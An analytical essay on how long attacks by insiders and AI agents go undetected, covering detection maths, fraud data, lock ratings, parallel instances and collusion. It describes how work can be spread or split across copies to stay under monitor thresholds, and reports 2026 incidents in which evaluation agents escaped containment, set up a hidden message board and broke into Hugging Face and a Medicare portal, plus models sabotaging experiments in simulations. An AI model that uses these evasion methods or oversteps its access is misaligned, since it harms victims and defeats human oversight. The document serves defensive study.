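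Suppose each act has a 1% chance of being noticed, independently of the others. The chance that 100 acts all go unnoticed is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that somebody notices at least one is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Even a monitor that misses 99 acts out of 100 is more likely than not to catch somebody by their 69th act, and the chance reaches 95% by the 299th. Somebody who acted once on each of 250 working days would have about a 92% chance of being caught.

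This favors the defender, but it depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the guards at a gate never search bags, the hundredth bag is as safe to carry through as the first. How much an insider gains by working slowly depends on what makes people notice.

#### Detection that depends on total work

A company might have an engineer read randomly chosen minutes of its agent's logs. If the engineer would recognise the harmful work on seeing it, every hour of that work carries about the same risk. Call the rate of detection λ per hour of work. The chance of finishing W hours of work unnoticed is then

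e^(−λW).

The formula depends only on the total hours of work, so spreading them over months does not help the attacker. The agent would need 12 hours to break into the customer database from the previous section. If λ is 0.05, or one detection per 20 hours of work on average, the probability that it finishes unnoticed is e^(−0.6), about 55%, whether it works for 12 hours in one night or for six minutes a day over 120 days.

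Spreading the work over many days can even hurt the attacker. If the company needs two hours to respond, it can't stop a continuous attack that it notices in the last two hours, so the attack succeeds about 61% of the time. An agent that works six minutes a day gets almost nothing done in those two hours, so its chance of success stays near 55%. Some risks also grow with each day that passes, whatever the agent does. If there is also a 1% chance each day that an audit or a routine change of credentials exposes the scheme, the chance of lasting the 120 days falls to about 16%.

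The rating still has some value in this case, even though D has no upper limit. If the database took 24 hours to force instead of 12, the agent's chance of finishing unnoticed would drop from 55% to 30%. No finite P guarantees safety, but each extra hour needed to force the barrier gives the defender another chance to notice.

#### Detection that depends on the size of each act

Many monitors react only to large acts. Suppose a company's monitor raises an alert when any account reads more than 1,000 customer records in a day. An agent that copied all 100,000 records in one night would trigger the alert, but an agent that copied 900 a day would finish in 112 days without ever triggering it. Against this kind of monitor, spreading out the work helps the attacker a great deal, and a longer D helps only the attacker.

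Most real monitoring lies somewhere between these extremes. A rough test of which way it leans is how much risk each half carries when an attacker splits one act in two. Splitting helps the attacker if each half carries less than half the risk of the whole act, makes no difference if each carries exactly half, and makes things worse if every login carries the same risk however little the attacker does once inside.

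In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch plant in Podolsk, south of Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90% in a series of small thefts. It is the best-known protracted theft of nuclear material, and Potter and Sokova (2002) call it the first case of nuclear trafficking in the former Soviet Union that mattered for the spread of nuclear weapons.

Smirnov described the theft in a 1996 interview for the American documentary series Frontline, titled *Yuri Smirnov* (the title uses a different first name). He weighed and recorded the uranium himself. The plant accepted a loss of about 3% in processing, but a careful worker lost less, and he reckoned he could keep about 1% a month without anyone noticing. He took one or two vials at a time, of roughly 60 grams each, while his colleagues were out smoking. Nobody searched bags at the exit, and the doors had no radiation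 detectors.

CSIS's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider* counts 25 to 30 thefts. Smirnov recalled that they took three and a half months, while PBS says five and adds that the uranium's removal left no trace in the plant's books. The thefts can hardly have taken more than a few hours of work in total.

Police found the uranium by luck in October 1992. Smirnov said he had met some neighbours at the railway station, and that the police were after them for stealing batteries from their factory and searched him too. *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* says the police suspected Smirnov himself of stealing equipment from Luch. In both accounts, they weren't looking for uranium. Smirnov had already stopped stealing by then. He had set out to match a 1,200-gram theft he had read about in a newspaper, and he stopped after passing it by about 300 grams.

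The IAEA says an operator has to detect a protracted theft before the insider accumulates the quantity he wants. Luch failed by that standard. The police recovered the uranium, but Luch's own controls might never have found the loss.

Thirty unnoticed thefts are also some evidence about the chance of detection per theft. If that chance had been 10%, Smirnov would have gone unnoticed all thirty times only about 4% of the time, compared with 74% if it had been 1%. The case therefore suggests that the chance was well below 10%, but it can't distinguish 1% from zero. It is also a single case, known mostly from the thief's own account, and it is in the literature only because he happened to be caught at a railway station.

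#### Adding up small acts

A defender can sometimes catch small acts by adding them up. A limit of 10,000 records in 30 days would catch the agent that copies 900 a day, on the twelfth day. The IAEA gives similar advice about investigations, since signals that seem insignificant individually may together point to a malicious act.

Adding up the weighings can reveal theft even when each theft is smaller than the error in the scales. Suppose each weighing is off by a random amount of typical size σ, and a thief takes half of σ each time. No single weighing would reveal the theft. After 36 thefts, 18σ is missing, while the random errors typically add up to 6σ because they partly cancel. The loss is three times the typical error in the total, so anyone who checked the total would have good reason to investigate.

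But the total has to be compared with the right baseline. At Luch the 3% allowance grew along with Smirnov's thefts, so a yearly total would have looked as normal as a daily one. To catch him, the plant would have needed to know how much uranium a careful worker lost. A company would have the same problem if it worked out its agent's "normal" behaviour from months in which the agent was already misbehaving.

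### Schemes that a monitor can't detect

The 63% figure assumes that every scheme has some chance of discovery. Suppose instead that 30% of the schemes an insider might choose are invisible to the monitor, and that each act in the other schemes has a 1% chance of detection as before. The chance that the monitor detects a randomly chosen scheme within n acts is

0.7 × (1 − 0.99^n).

This comes to 44% after 100 acts and 67% after 300. It never exceeds 70%, however many times the insider repeats the act. For the 30% that this monitor cannot see, its D is infinite, and a stronger barrier would only delay the result.

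The insider may also know which schemes are invisible. The 70% figure holds only for somebody who picks a scheme at random, and Smirnov, who knew the accounting system, did not. An insider who can find the invisible schemes and prefers them is much less likely to be detected than the average suggests.

In this example, about 90% of the schemes that reach 300 acts without an alarm are ones the monitor could never have detected, so running it for another year would catch few of them. A second monitor would help, but only with schemes that it can detect and the first one can't.

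Blind spots seem a particular danger when a company uses one AI model to review another. A model that mistakes one kind of harmful act for routine work may do so every time, whereas a tired security guard may spot on Tuesday what he missed on Monday. A hundred reviews by that model therefore give far fewer than a hundred independent chances to catch the act. In the test by Lynch and colleagues, the reviewing model's wrong labels were systematic errors of this kind.

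### How long people have gone unnoticed

Records of fraud and computer intrusion give some idea of real values of D, but they contain only cases that somebody eventually discovered.

#### Employees who defraud their organisations

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly surveys its members about frauds that people commit against their own employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median fraud went on for 12 months before anyone detected it. That figure was 18 months in the 2016 edition, but it has stayed at 12 since 2022.

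| Time before detection | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months or less | 33% | $40,000 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 |
| 13–18 months | 9% | $150,000 |
| 19–24 months | 13% | $168,000 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 |
| 37–48 months | 4% | $429,000 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 |
| More than 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 |

These durations are roughly what a constant rate of detection would produce. With a median of 12 months, a constant rate would leave about 3% of frauds running after five years, and ACFE found 5%. About half of the frauds that lasted a year were detected in the second. On these figures, a fraud that has lasted a year is about as likely to last another as it was to last the first.

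The near match could be a coincidence, so it doesn't establish that e^(−λW) describes fraud. The table mixes many kinds of scheme, some much easier to detect than others. It also can't show whether some frauds are never detected, because those frauds never reach ACFE.

ACFE's selection of cases probably distorts the median too. It asked each examiner for the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and accepted only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who committed the fraud. Large frauds tend to last longer, which would make 12 months too high for a typical detected fraud. Leaving out undetected frauds would make the median too low, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

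The median rose with rank, from 8 months for ordinary employees to 14 for managers and 23 for owners and executives. This fits the IAEA's view that authority is an advantage, since a senior person can overrule the people who might ask questions.

How long a fraud lasts also seems to depend on how it is detected. The median duration was 6 months for frauds uncovered by surveillance and 7 for those uncovered by automated monitoring, compared with 12 for tips and 24 when the police told the organisation. ACFE concludes that active methods can find fraud up to four times faster. Some of that gap may exist because automated monitoring catches the kinds of fraud that show up early, rather than because it would have caught the others sooner. Even six months is very long compared with a barrier rating measured in minutes.

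An older American study found longer delays. In *Insider Threat Study* (2012), Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues examined 67 insider frauds in and around the financial sector for CERT, a security research programme at Carnegie Mellon University. The insiders had typically worked for their organisations for more than five years before starting the fraud, and the organisations then took almost 32 months on average to detect it.

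Frauds by managers lasted 33 months, and frauds by non-managers lasted 18. Managers committed about half of the frauds, so these figures can't average to 32 months. They presumably come from different subsets of cases or a different measure. The gap between the groups is probably more reliable than either figure, since ACFE found a similar gap.

Cummings and colleagues concluded that criminals who took a "low and slow" approach did more damage and escaped detection for longer. In their figures, though, the extra damage was small compared with the extra time. Cases that lasted at least 32 months cost about $479,000 on average, only a quarter more than the $383,000 average for shorter ones.

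These cases were selected more narrowly than ACFE's. They came from US Secret Service files, and all but one of the 67 ended in a conviction. Frauds that employers settled quietly would be missing, and employers often do this, since ACFE reports that only 54% of its cases went to law enforcement. Cummings and colleagues warn that their results are hard to generalise.

#### Intruders in computer systems

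Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, looked for real values of P, D and R in a public database of 5,856 security breach reports up to 2016. Of these, 1,795 involved hacking or malware, and only 150 of those gave an exact time to discovery. The average time was 198 days. Defenders discovered about a third of these attacks within 60 days and 72% within 198 days, so a minority of very long cases pulls the average up.

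The 150 cases are a poor sample of intrusions. Farhang and Grossklags dropped reports that gave only a unit, such as "minutes" or "hours", which probably removed many quick discoveries and raised the average. The longest delay, six years, may result from an incorrect incident date. The sample also omits breaches that victims never discovered or never made public, which may well lower the average. The figures are ten years old and describe outside intruders rather than insiders.

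The database had even less on protection time. Five reports recorded how long the intruders took to remove data, and four also gave an exact time to discovery. In all four, the data was gone before anyone noticed. Removal took 7 days and discovery 10 in the first case, 2 days and 15 in the second, two weeks and a month in the third, and two months and a year in the fourth. Schwartau's condition therefore failed each time before the response began. Four cases prove very little, and an attack that defenders stopped in time would be less likely to appear among them.

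Farhang and Grossklags also built a mathematical model of an attacker who keeps coming back. The attacker tries to take over a system at regular intervals, and the defender checks it at regular intervals. A check that happens while the attack is still in progress finds nothing. If the defender checks often enough compared with the attacker's schedule, the attacker holds the system after each attack for an average of

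(time between checks) ÷ 2 + D + R.

The formula doesn't include P because a stronger barrier delays each takeover but doesn't shorten the wait for the next check, which averages half the interval between checks. With a check every 20 days, a detection time of 5 days and a reaction time of 2, the attacker holds the system for an average of 17 days per takeover. Checking every 10 days would reduce that to 12, while doubling P would leave it at 17, provided the checks were still frequent enough for the formula to apply.

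This supports putting effort into detection when an attacker has no deadline, although the model's assumptions favor that result. In the model, the attacker starts new attempts on the same schedule however strong the barrier is, but a real attacker might make fewer attempts against a stronger barrier. The model also gives D a fixed value and leaves out attacks that the defender never detects. If the defender had a blind spot, some checks would find nothing however often the defender repeated them.

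#### From an employee's year to an agent's

People caught most of these human insiders by noticing something odd. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds ACFE studied, and more than half of the tips came from fellow employees. Automated monitoring uncovered about 3%. Software was known to have helped detect only 6% of the cases that Cummings and colleagues studied. ACFE reports that 84% of fraudsters showed at least one behavioural warning sign.

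An AI agent that works mostly alone gives colleagues much less to notice, since it doesn't refuse to take holidays or suddenly become friendly with a supplier. But a company can log everything its agent does. The human figures are therefore a rough guide at best to how long an agent would go unnoticed, and agents haven't been in use long enough for their incident records to include five-year delays.

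The human delays are also measured in calendar time, while barriers are rated in working time, and an agent can fit far more work into a month than an employee can. Suppose the coding agent runs around the clock and spends 5% of its time, or 72 minutes a day, on an attack that nobody notices. It would reach the database's 12-hour rating on the tenth day. If the attack went unnoticed for 12 months, as the median fraud in ACFE's survey did, a single instance would spend 438 hours on it.

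## What many parallel instances add

Those 438 hours come from a single instance, and companies often run many at once. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, "often in concurrent sessions". If 100 instances of the coding agent each spent 72 minutes a day on the customer database, they would work a total of 120 hours a day, ten times the database's 12-hour rating. How often they would get in, if at all, depends on whether they can divide the work and on what the 12 hours measure.

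### Calendar time, working time and labour

The length of an attack can be measured in at least three ways. Calendar time runs from the first act to the last, including nights and weekends. Net working time excludes pauses, as UL's clock does. Total labour is the sum of every participant's working time. All three are the same for a lone burglar who never pauses.

| Attack | Calendar time | Net working time | Total labour |
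|---|---|---|---|
| UL's crew of two on a TL-30 safe, without pauses | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| The night watchman, ten minutes a night | About 48 hours | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| One instance on the database, 72 minutes a day | About 9 days | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Twenty instances on the database, sharing the work equally | 36 minutes | 36 minutes | 12 hours |

Months without review give an attacker more calendar time, and running copies lets the attacker do more work in the same amount of time. A rating given only in minutes doesn't show how well a barrier would withstand either.

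### Ratings in man-hours

Some ratings already count labour. UL 768, the standard published as Underwriters Laboratories' *Combination Locks* (2006), includes a test of manipulation, which means opening the lock by working the dial without altering or damaging anything. According to Lockwiki's summary, *UL 768*, the stronger Group 1 locks must resist this for 20 hours, which can be one man working for 20 hours, two men for 10, and so on. The DoD Lock Program, which advises the US military on such equipment, gives the figure as 20 man-hours on its page *Mechanical Combination Locks*.

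The General Services Administration (GSA), which writes the US government's specifications for security containers, uses the same unit. GSA's *Filing Cabinet, Security, Maps and Plans, General Filing, and Storage* (2001) requires a Class 5 cabinet to resist forced entry for 10 man-minutes, covert entry for 30 man-minutes and surreptitious entry for 20 man-hours. A Class 6 cabinet has no forced-entry requirement.

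An attack that leaves no trace therefore has to take 120 times as much labour as one that leaves obvious damage. This makes sense if somebody will soon notice a broken cabinet but may never notice a manipulated lock, because P has to be larger where D is likely to be larger.

The figures are still current. GSA's 2015 amendment, *Filing Cabinet, Security, Maps and Plans, General Filing and Storage*, changed the rules on tools but not the times. The DoD Lock Program's *Security Filing Cabinets* gives the same times for ordinary filing cabinets. GSA last revised the specification for those cabinets in February 2023, according to MBA USA's *The Latest Revision of AA-F-358*, a locksmith-training newsletter.

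Ratings in man-hours don't show how quickly an attacker with many copies could get into a cabinet, because the government's tests use very small crews. GSA lets no more than two people work on a cabinet at once. Dividing 20 man-hours by two gives ten hours, which a test can check. Dividing by 1,000 gives 72 seconds, which is absurd because a thousand people can't turn one dial at the same time.

Machines don't remove this limit. GSA's *Locks, Combination, Electromechanical* (2011) lets testers use automatic dialling devices and computer analysis, and still requires the lock to hold for 20 man-hours. The lock must also have at least a million combinations, so a device would have to try at least about 14 a second to get through them all in 20 hours. A second device couldn't work at the same time, because the lock has only one dial.

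These ratings are also easy to misread. GSA's clock stops for rest and safety precautions but keeps running while a tester changes or repairs a tool, so ten minutes on it may include less cutting than ten minutes on UL's clock. The DoD Lock Program's *Introduction to GSA approved Security Containers* lists the same ratings as plain hours and minutes. Someone who took its "20 hours" literally would expect two people to need 20 hours, but the test requires only ten.

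The man-hours also exclude preparation, since GSA gives its testers time to study the design and work out their methods before the clock starts. With software, copies may help most during preparation, because many instances can look for a weakness at once and the one that finds it can tell the rest. Copies may therefore greatly shorten the database's 12 hours if those hours include the search for a method, but they may save less time if the method is already known at the start.

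### How much time copies save

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the saving when only part of a job can be divided. Let f be the share of the work that instances can do in parallel and n the number of instances. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

Suppose an attack takes one instance 20 hours and f is 0.95, so 19 hours of the work can be shared among instances and one hour has to be done in sequence. A thousand instances finish the shared part in just over a minute, but the attack takes about 61 minutes in total, a speed-up of 19.6 times. Adding more instances can't reduce the total to less than an hour.

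The table gives the time for the same 20 hours of labour at three values of f.

| Instances | f = 0.5 | f = 0.95 | f = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| 2 | 15 hours | 10.5 hours | 10.1 hours |
| 10 | 11 hours | 2.9 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 100 | 10.1 hours | 71 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 1,000 | 10 hours | 61 minutes | 13 minutes |

At f = 0.95, the first ten instances save 17 hours, while going from 100 to 1,000 saves only ten minutes. A defender may therefore not need to know whether an attacker has 100 instances or 1,000. The value of f matters more, but it is hard to estimate for an attack that nobody has tried.

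Legitimate work runs into the same limit. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* uses Amdahl's law to explain why human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Requiring a person to approve every change also slows down a misbehaving agent, but the company may drop that requirement if it delays legitimate work too much.

Some attacks are random searches, in which every try has the same small chance of success regardless of earlier tries. If one instance needs T hours on average, n independent instances need T/n, because the search ends as soon as any of them succeeds. If T is 20 hours, 1,000 instances would need 72 seconds on average, though their combined working time would still average 20 hours.

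Other work is sequential, because each step needs the result of the one before. Copies don't reduce its net working time, but they can reduce its calendar time by taking turns, provided each can pick up where the last one stopped. Twenty instances that each spent 5% of the day on the database could finish in 12 hours by working in relay, while one instance would need about nine days.

### Why a fixed response time becomes a problem

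Running many copies of an agent reduces the protection time P, but not the response time R when the response depends on people. Somebody still has to see the alert, understand it and decide what to shut down.

Suppose the company would notice an attack on the customer database after one hour and need two more to stop it, so D + R is 3 hours. P is 12 hours against a single instance, so Schwartau's condition, P > D + R, holds. If 95% of the work can be divided, five instances reduce P to 2.9 hours, and the condition fails.

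If only 70% can be divided, 3.6 hours of work have to happen in sequence, and the condition holds against any number of instances. In general, a barrier that takes one instance P hours is safe against unlimited copies if

(1 − f) × P > D + R.

This is a harder condition to meet than Schwartau's, but the defender doesn't have to guess how many copies there will be.

Months of unobserved work and parallel copies weaken the same 12-hour rating in different ways. A slow attack succeeds because the detection time, D, is long, and a faster response wouldn't help because nobody has noticed the attack. A parallel attack can succeed even when D is a minute, because the work is finished before anyone can act. A company that read all of its agents' logs every evening would have a good chance of catching the agent that works on the database for 72 minutes a day, but little chance of stopping a hundred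 instances that began after lunch.

An attacker can also stay under a monitor's limit by running many instances of an agent at once instead of spreading the work over many days. The agent that copied 900 customer records a day, just under the monitor's limit, needed 112 days to copy them all. With 112 instances, each using its own account, the copying takes one day and no account exceeds the limit. Tracking a 30-day total for each account would not catch them either, because each instance stops after 900 records. To catch them, the company would have to add up the records read across all accounts.

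### Whether copies really multiply effort

These calculations assume that n copies do n times as much useful work as one, which probably overstates what an attacker gains from running copies of the same model.

#### Shared mistakes

Suppose fifty copies of one model each make one attempt on a barrier, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.5%. But the copies have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes, so if one overlooks an approach, the others may too.

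Now suppose the model can produce a workable approach to only 40% of barriers, and that each attempt on one of those succeeds 25% of the time. The average success rate is still 10% per attempt, but fifty copies get through a randomly chosen barrier only about 40% of the time, and five thousand copies would do no better. A monitor's blind spots limit detection in the same way.

How alike copies are seems to vary with the model and the task. In the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the experiment in about half of its runs, while DeepSeek V4 tampered with the founder's records every time. These runs are weak evidence here because they tested how models behave rather than whether they can break through a barrier. Whoever directs the copies could also make them less alike by giving them different instructions or using several models.

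The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes nine Claude agents working together productively on an AI safety research project that Anthropic published in April 2026. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. In 800 cumulative hours, they closed 97% of the performance gap that the project set out to close, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week.

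If the nine agents split the 800 hours equally and ran without pauses, each worked for about 89 hours, so the project took less than four days. Two people working a 40-hour week put in 80 hours. On those assumptions, the agents worked ten times the hours in less calendar time and got about four times the result. This comparison with people doesn't show how much more nine agents achieve than one agent would with the same 800 hours. It would also understate the agents' hourly productivity if the last part of a gap is harder to close than the first.

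#### Traces and extra activity

The nine agents shared their findings through a common forum. Sharing reduces duplicated work, but it also leaves a record the company can read. Agents usually have to communicate through files or messages on somebody's computer systems, whereas two dishonest employees can talk in the car park. A large group may have a lot to communicate, like the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that, according to METR, joined the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

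Some copies may need very few messages to coordinate. Instances of the same model that read the same files could arrive at the same plan separately, leaving no conversation to find. The number of instances might not look suspicious either at a company like OpenAI, where researchers routinely run several sessions at once.

An attack that takes more labour gives the defender more to notice. With the random log checks from the previous section, the defender has about a 45% chance of noticing an attack that takes 12 hours of labour, whether one instance does the work or a hundred share it. If the instances duplicate one another's efforts and use 36 hours of labour in total, the chance rises to about 83%.

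Noticing the attack prevents the theft only if the company still has time to respond. At f = 0.95, a hundred instances would finish the 12 hours of work in 43 minutes. A company that needs two hours to respond would always be too late, even if it were more likely to notice the parallel attack than a single instance. It would stop a single instance working continuously about 39% of the time.

The people who might notice could also have far more to read. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Each employee would then have to monitor as much work as 100 to 1,000 people produce.

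Copies have a serious weakness, because catching one may be enough to stop them all. A company that finds one instance misbehaving can suspend every instance of that model or cancel the credentials they share. The police can't do this with a gang of burglars. But someone at the company has to suspect the other instances and be willing to halt their legitimate work.

### Collusion between employees and between copies

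The closest human equivalent to many parallel instances is collusion, which the IAEA defines as cooperation with another insider adversary or an external one for an illegal or malicious purpose. Its guide treats evaluating measures against collusion as a separate task from evaluating protective measures in general.

Groups of employees are hard to evaluate partly because there are so many possible groups. A site with 100 employees has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three. Each group may combine access, authority and knowledge that no member has alone, so an evaluator who has checked every employee individually still doesn't know what two of them could do together.

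Human collusion is hard to start, though, because an employee who wants an accomplice has to approach somebody who may refuse and report the conversation. Colleagues' tips exposed many of the frauds in ACFE's survey. Copies of a model may not need to recruit one another if the situation that leads one to misbehave has the same effect on the rest.

The two-person rule, which the IAEA lists among its administrative measures, requires two people for a sensitive task. It offers less protection if both roles are filled by instances of one model that tend to behave alike. Suppose 1% of employees would take part in a theft. If their choices are independent, the chance that both members of a randomly chosen pair would take part is 1 in 10,000. Now suppose a company uses two instances of a model that would misbehave in 1% of situations. If the instances always behave alike, the chance that both misbehave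 is 1 in 100, the same as for one instance alone. If the second instance went along with the first only half the time, the chance would be 1 in 200, still 50 times the figure for the two employees.

Dividing up access has the same weakness. A company could give one instance the source code repository and another the cloud account, so that neither could do much harm alone. This would help if only one instance misread a ticket, but much less if both were inclined to do the same thing, because together they would have all the access the company had tried to separate.

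### What an agent-hour is worth

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic gave a figure of about 30,000 agents running at once. This figure can't be soundly converted into years of human work or into lock ratings. If an agent-hour were the same as a human hour, 30,000 agents would do about 15 years of one person's work every hour (at 2,000 hours a year), or enough to match the 20 man-hour ratings of 1,500 locks.

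An agent can read more in an hour than a person can in a week, then spend the next hour stuck on something a person would sort out in five minutes. It may also sit idle while it waits for a program to finish. The conversion between agent-hours and human hours therefore differs for every task, and some tasks have no conversion, such as turning a dial, which an agent can't do because it has no hands.

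Published figures on how long agents can work are easy to misread for the same reason. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. METR's hours measure how long a task would take a skilled person, not how long the model runs. The model also has to succeed at tasks of that length only half the time. A 16-hour result therefore doesn't mean the model would get through a barrier with a 16 man-hour rating, or that it would need 16 hours to do so.

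We also can't tell from the number of agents running at once how many are working on the same thing, since 30,000 agents could be doing 30,000 unrelated jobs. But an attack may not need many of them. If the database's 12 hours were agent-hours and agents could divide 95% of the work, thirty of them, or one in a thousand, would finish in 59 minutes.

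## What the record of 2026 shows about agents' access, working time and detection

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents converged on one target. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software and meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. Agents in the test broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators have published accounts of the attack, which provide real dates and counts to compare with the invented customer database example.

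### From a shared server to Hugging Face

The agents started from OpenAI's internal package server, from which they fetched the software they needed for a task. OpenAI had given them shared credentials for this server. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent first wrote its own file to the server on 20 April. On 12 May another agent, whose task depended on a missing file, left a note asking others to upload it. Agents in separate runs found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. The shared credentials let the agents do this without exploiting a security flaw.

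People at OpenAI noticed parts of this early. Around 26 May, when agents first used the server to reach the internet, an internal team saw some of the forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to a cyber evaluation and the message board, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The agents carried on until their own traffic made the server unavailable late on 4 July. Responders then found the administrator-level break-in and took the server offline on 5 July.

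OpenAI had a rebuilt server running at 01:16 on 6 July (times for this incident are in UTC). The company had blocked the known weaknesses and withdrawn the shared credential from new work. It restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July. The repaired barrier had lasted less than two days, including at most about a day with the evaluations running.

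Agents set up a new message board later that day. On 10 July one of them posted 14 sets of Hugging Face users' credentials that it had found exposed on the internet. Agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, and first ran a command on one at 16:07. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrative access across several clusters, or groups of servers. By 13 July they had also downloaded four private code repositories.

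Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. The average was about 163 actions an hour for four and a half days. The count includes an earlier stage in which the agents moved through other companies' systems.

#### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion earlier that week, when a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts connected several signals. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. The agents had about 58 hours between the first leak of internal data and the last recorded action, most of them at a weekend. That is close to the 64 hours the burglars had in the shop without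 an alarm. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests, though the company doesn't say so, that the weekend delayed its response.

On 19 July, eight days after the first leak, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems rather than about the leak. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that Hugging Face had already revoked credentials from that set while dealing with its own intrusion, and that this was how OpenAI found out who the attacker was.

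OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. It told them almost as soon as it knew, so finding out took nearly all of the nine days between the first leak and the notification.

The detection time, D, is harder to establish for the earlier activity on the package server. Somebody at OpenAI saw the message board within 14 days of the first note, and the alert of 27 June came within about a day of the agents' gaining administrator rights. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. Schwartau's condition, P > D + R, assumes that a defender who notices an attack will start to respond. On 27 June the defender noticed, investigated and let the run continue, so a D of one day gave little protection. Sandia's rule that an alarm counts only once an operator has assessed it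 doesn't help here either, because operators assessed this alarm and got it wrong.

The message board also shows that information can fail to reach the people in a company who need it. A team saw the board in May and responders identified it in June, but OpenAI reports that in early July the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't grasp that it existed or why it mattered.

#### The response on 19 July

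The break-in at OpenAI on 19 July is the only episode with a clear reaction time. The alert came at 12:03. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and at 15:59 they took full control of one of the underlying machines. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert.

When the alarm sounded, the delay remaining for the secrets, in Sandia's terms, was 2 hours and 40 minutes. The response needed to be more than twice as fast to protect them, and detecting the agents a few minutes earlier would have made no difference.

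OpenAI claims, with hindsight, that the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. If that is right, a day's warning would have been ample if the team had reacted as it did on 19 July, but would not have helped if it had reacted as it did on 27 June, when eight days passed before anybody took the server offline.

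### An hour on the Medicare portal

The year's other well-documented case involved one agent and took about an hour. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research public medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November, says that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Between about four and five in the morning of 19 June, Australian time, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. (Some reports give 18 June, which was still the date in the United States.)

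The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs the portal, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. It found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or kept any access.

The delays were much longer than the attack:

| Step | Date (Australian time) | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
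| Agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia reads the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The prime minister announces the breach | 24 September | 97 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts one more day before the email because it starts from 18 June. Either way, OpenAI did not notice the agent's hour of work for up to 54 days, about 1,300 times as long as the work took. OpenAI found it only by reviewing past evaluation and training runs, which Information Age puts in the billions.

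OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to tell anybody in Australia. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its email went to a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day, and the agency opened it almost 36 hours later. The agency's security team began checking the reported weakness on Monday 14 September.

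Services Australia never detected the agent itself. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will also ask why. For an organisation that doesn't detect an intrusion, D includes every step of somebody else's process:

D for Services Australia = 54 days for OpenAI to notice + 29 to tell + 1 to read the email = 84 days.

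Halving OpenAI's detection time would have cut this to 57 days, and telling Services Australia on the day of discovery would have cut it to 55. The two changes would have helped the victim almost equally, but only the first involves monitoring agents.

Disclosure may stay slow for such cases. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware explains that cases affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track", apparently for security reasons, although OpenAI says it intends to publish a first notice as soon as possible. Security is a good reason to delay telling the public about a weakness until it is fixed, but it doesn't justify a delay in telling Services Australia, which had to fix it.

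### Insiders at the developer, outsiders elsewhere

OpenAI had given the agents access, but Hugging Face and Services Australia had not. The table lists these relationships separately, and also lists detection separately from disclosure. An empty cell means that no date or figure is available.

| Where the agents acted | Access the organisation had given them | Activity | Instances | Developer noticed | Affected organisation told | Public told |
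|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package server | Shared credentials until early July | 12 May to 20 July, with a break from 5 July | About 1,200 on the main message board in July | In part on 26 May and 27 June | | 5 August |
| Hugging Face | None | 11 to 13 July | About 700 | 20 July | 20 July (it had already noticed) | 16 July, by Hugging Face |
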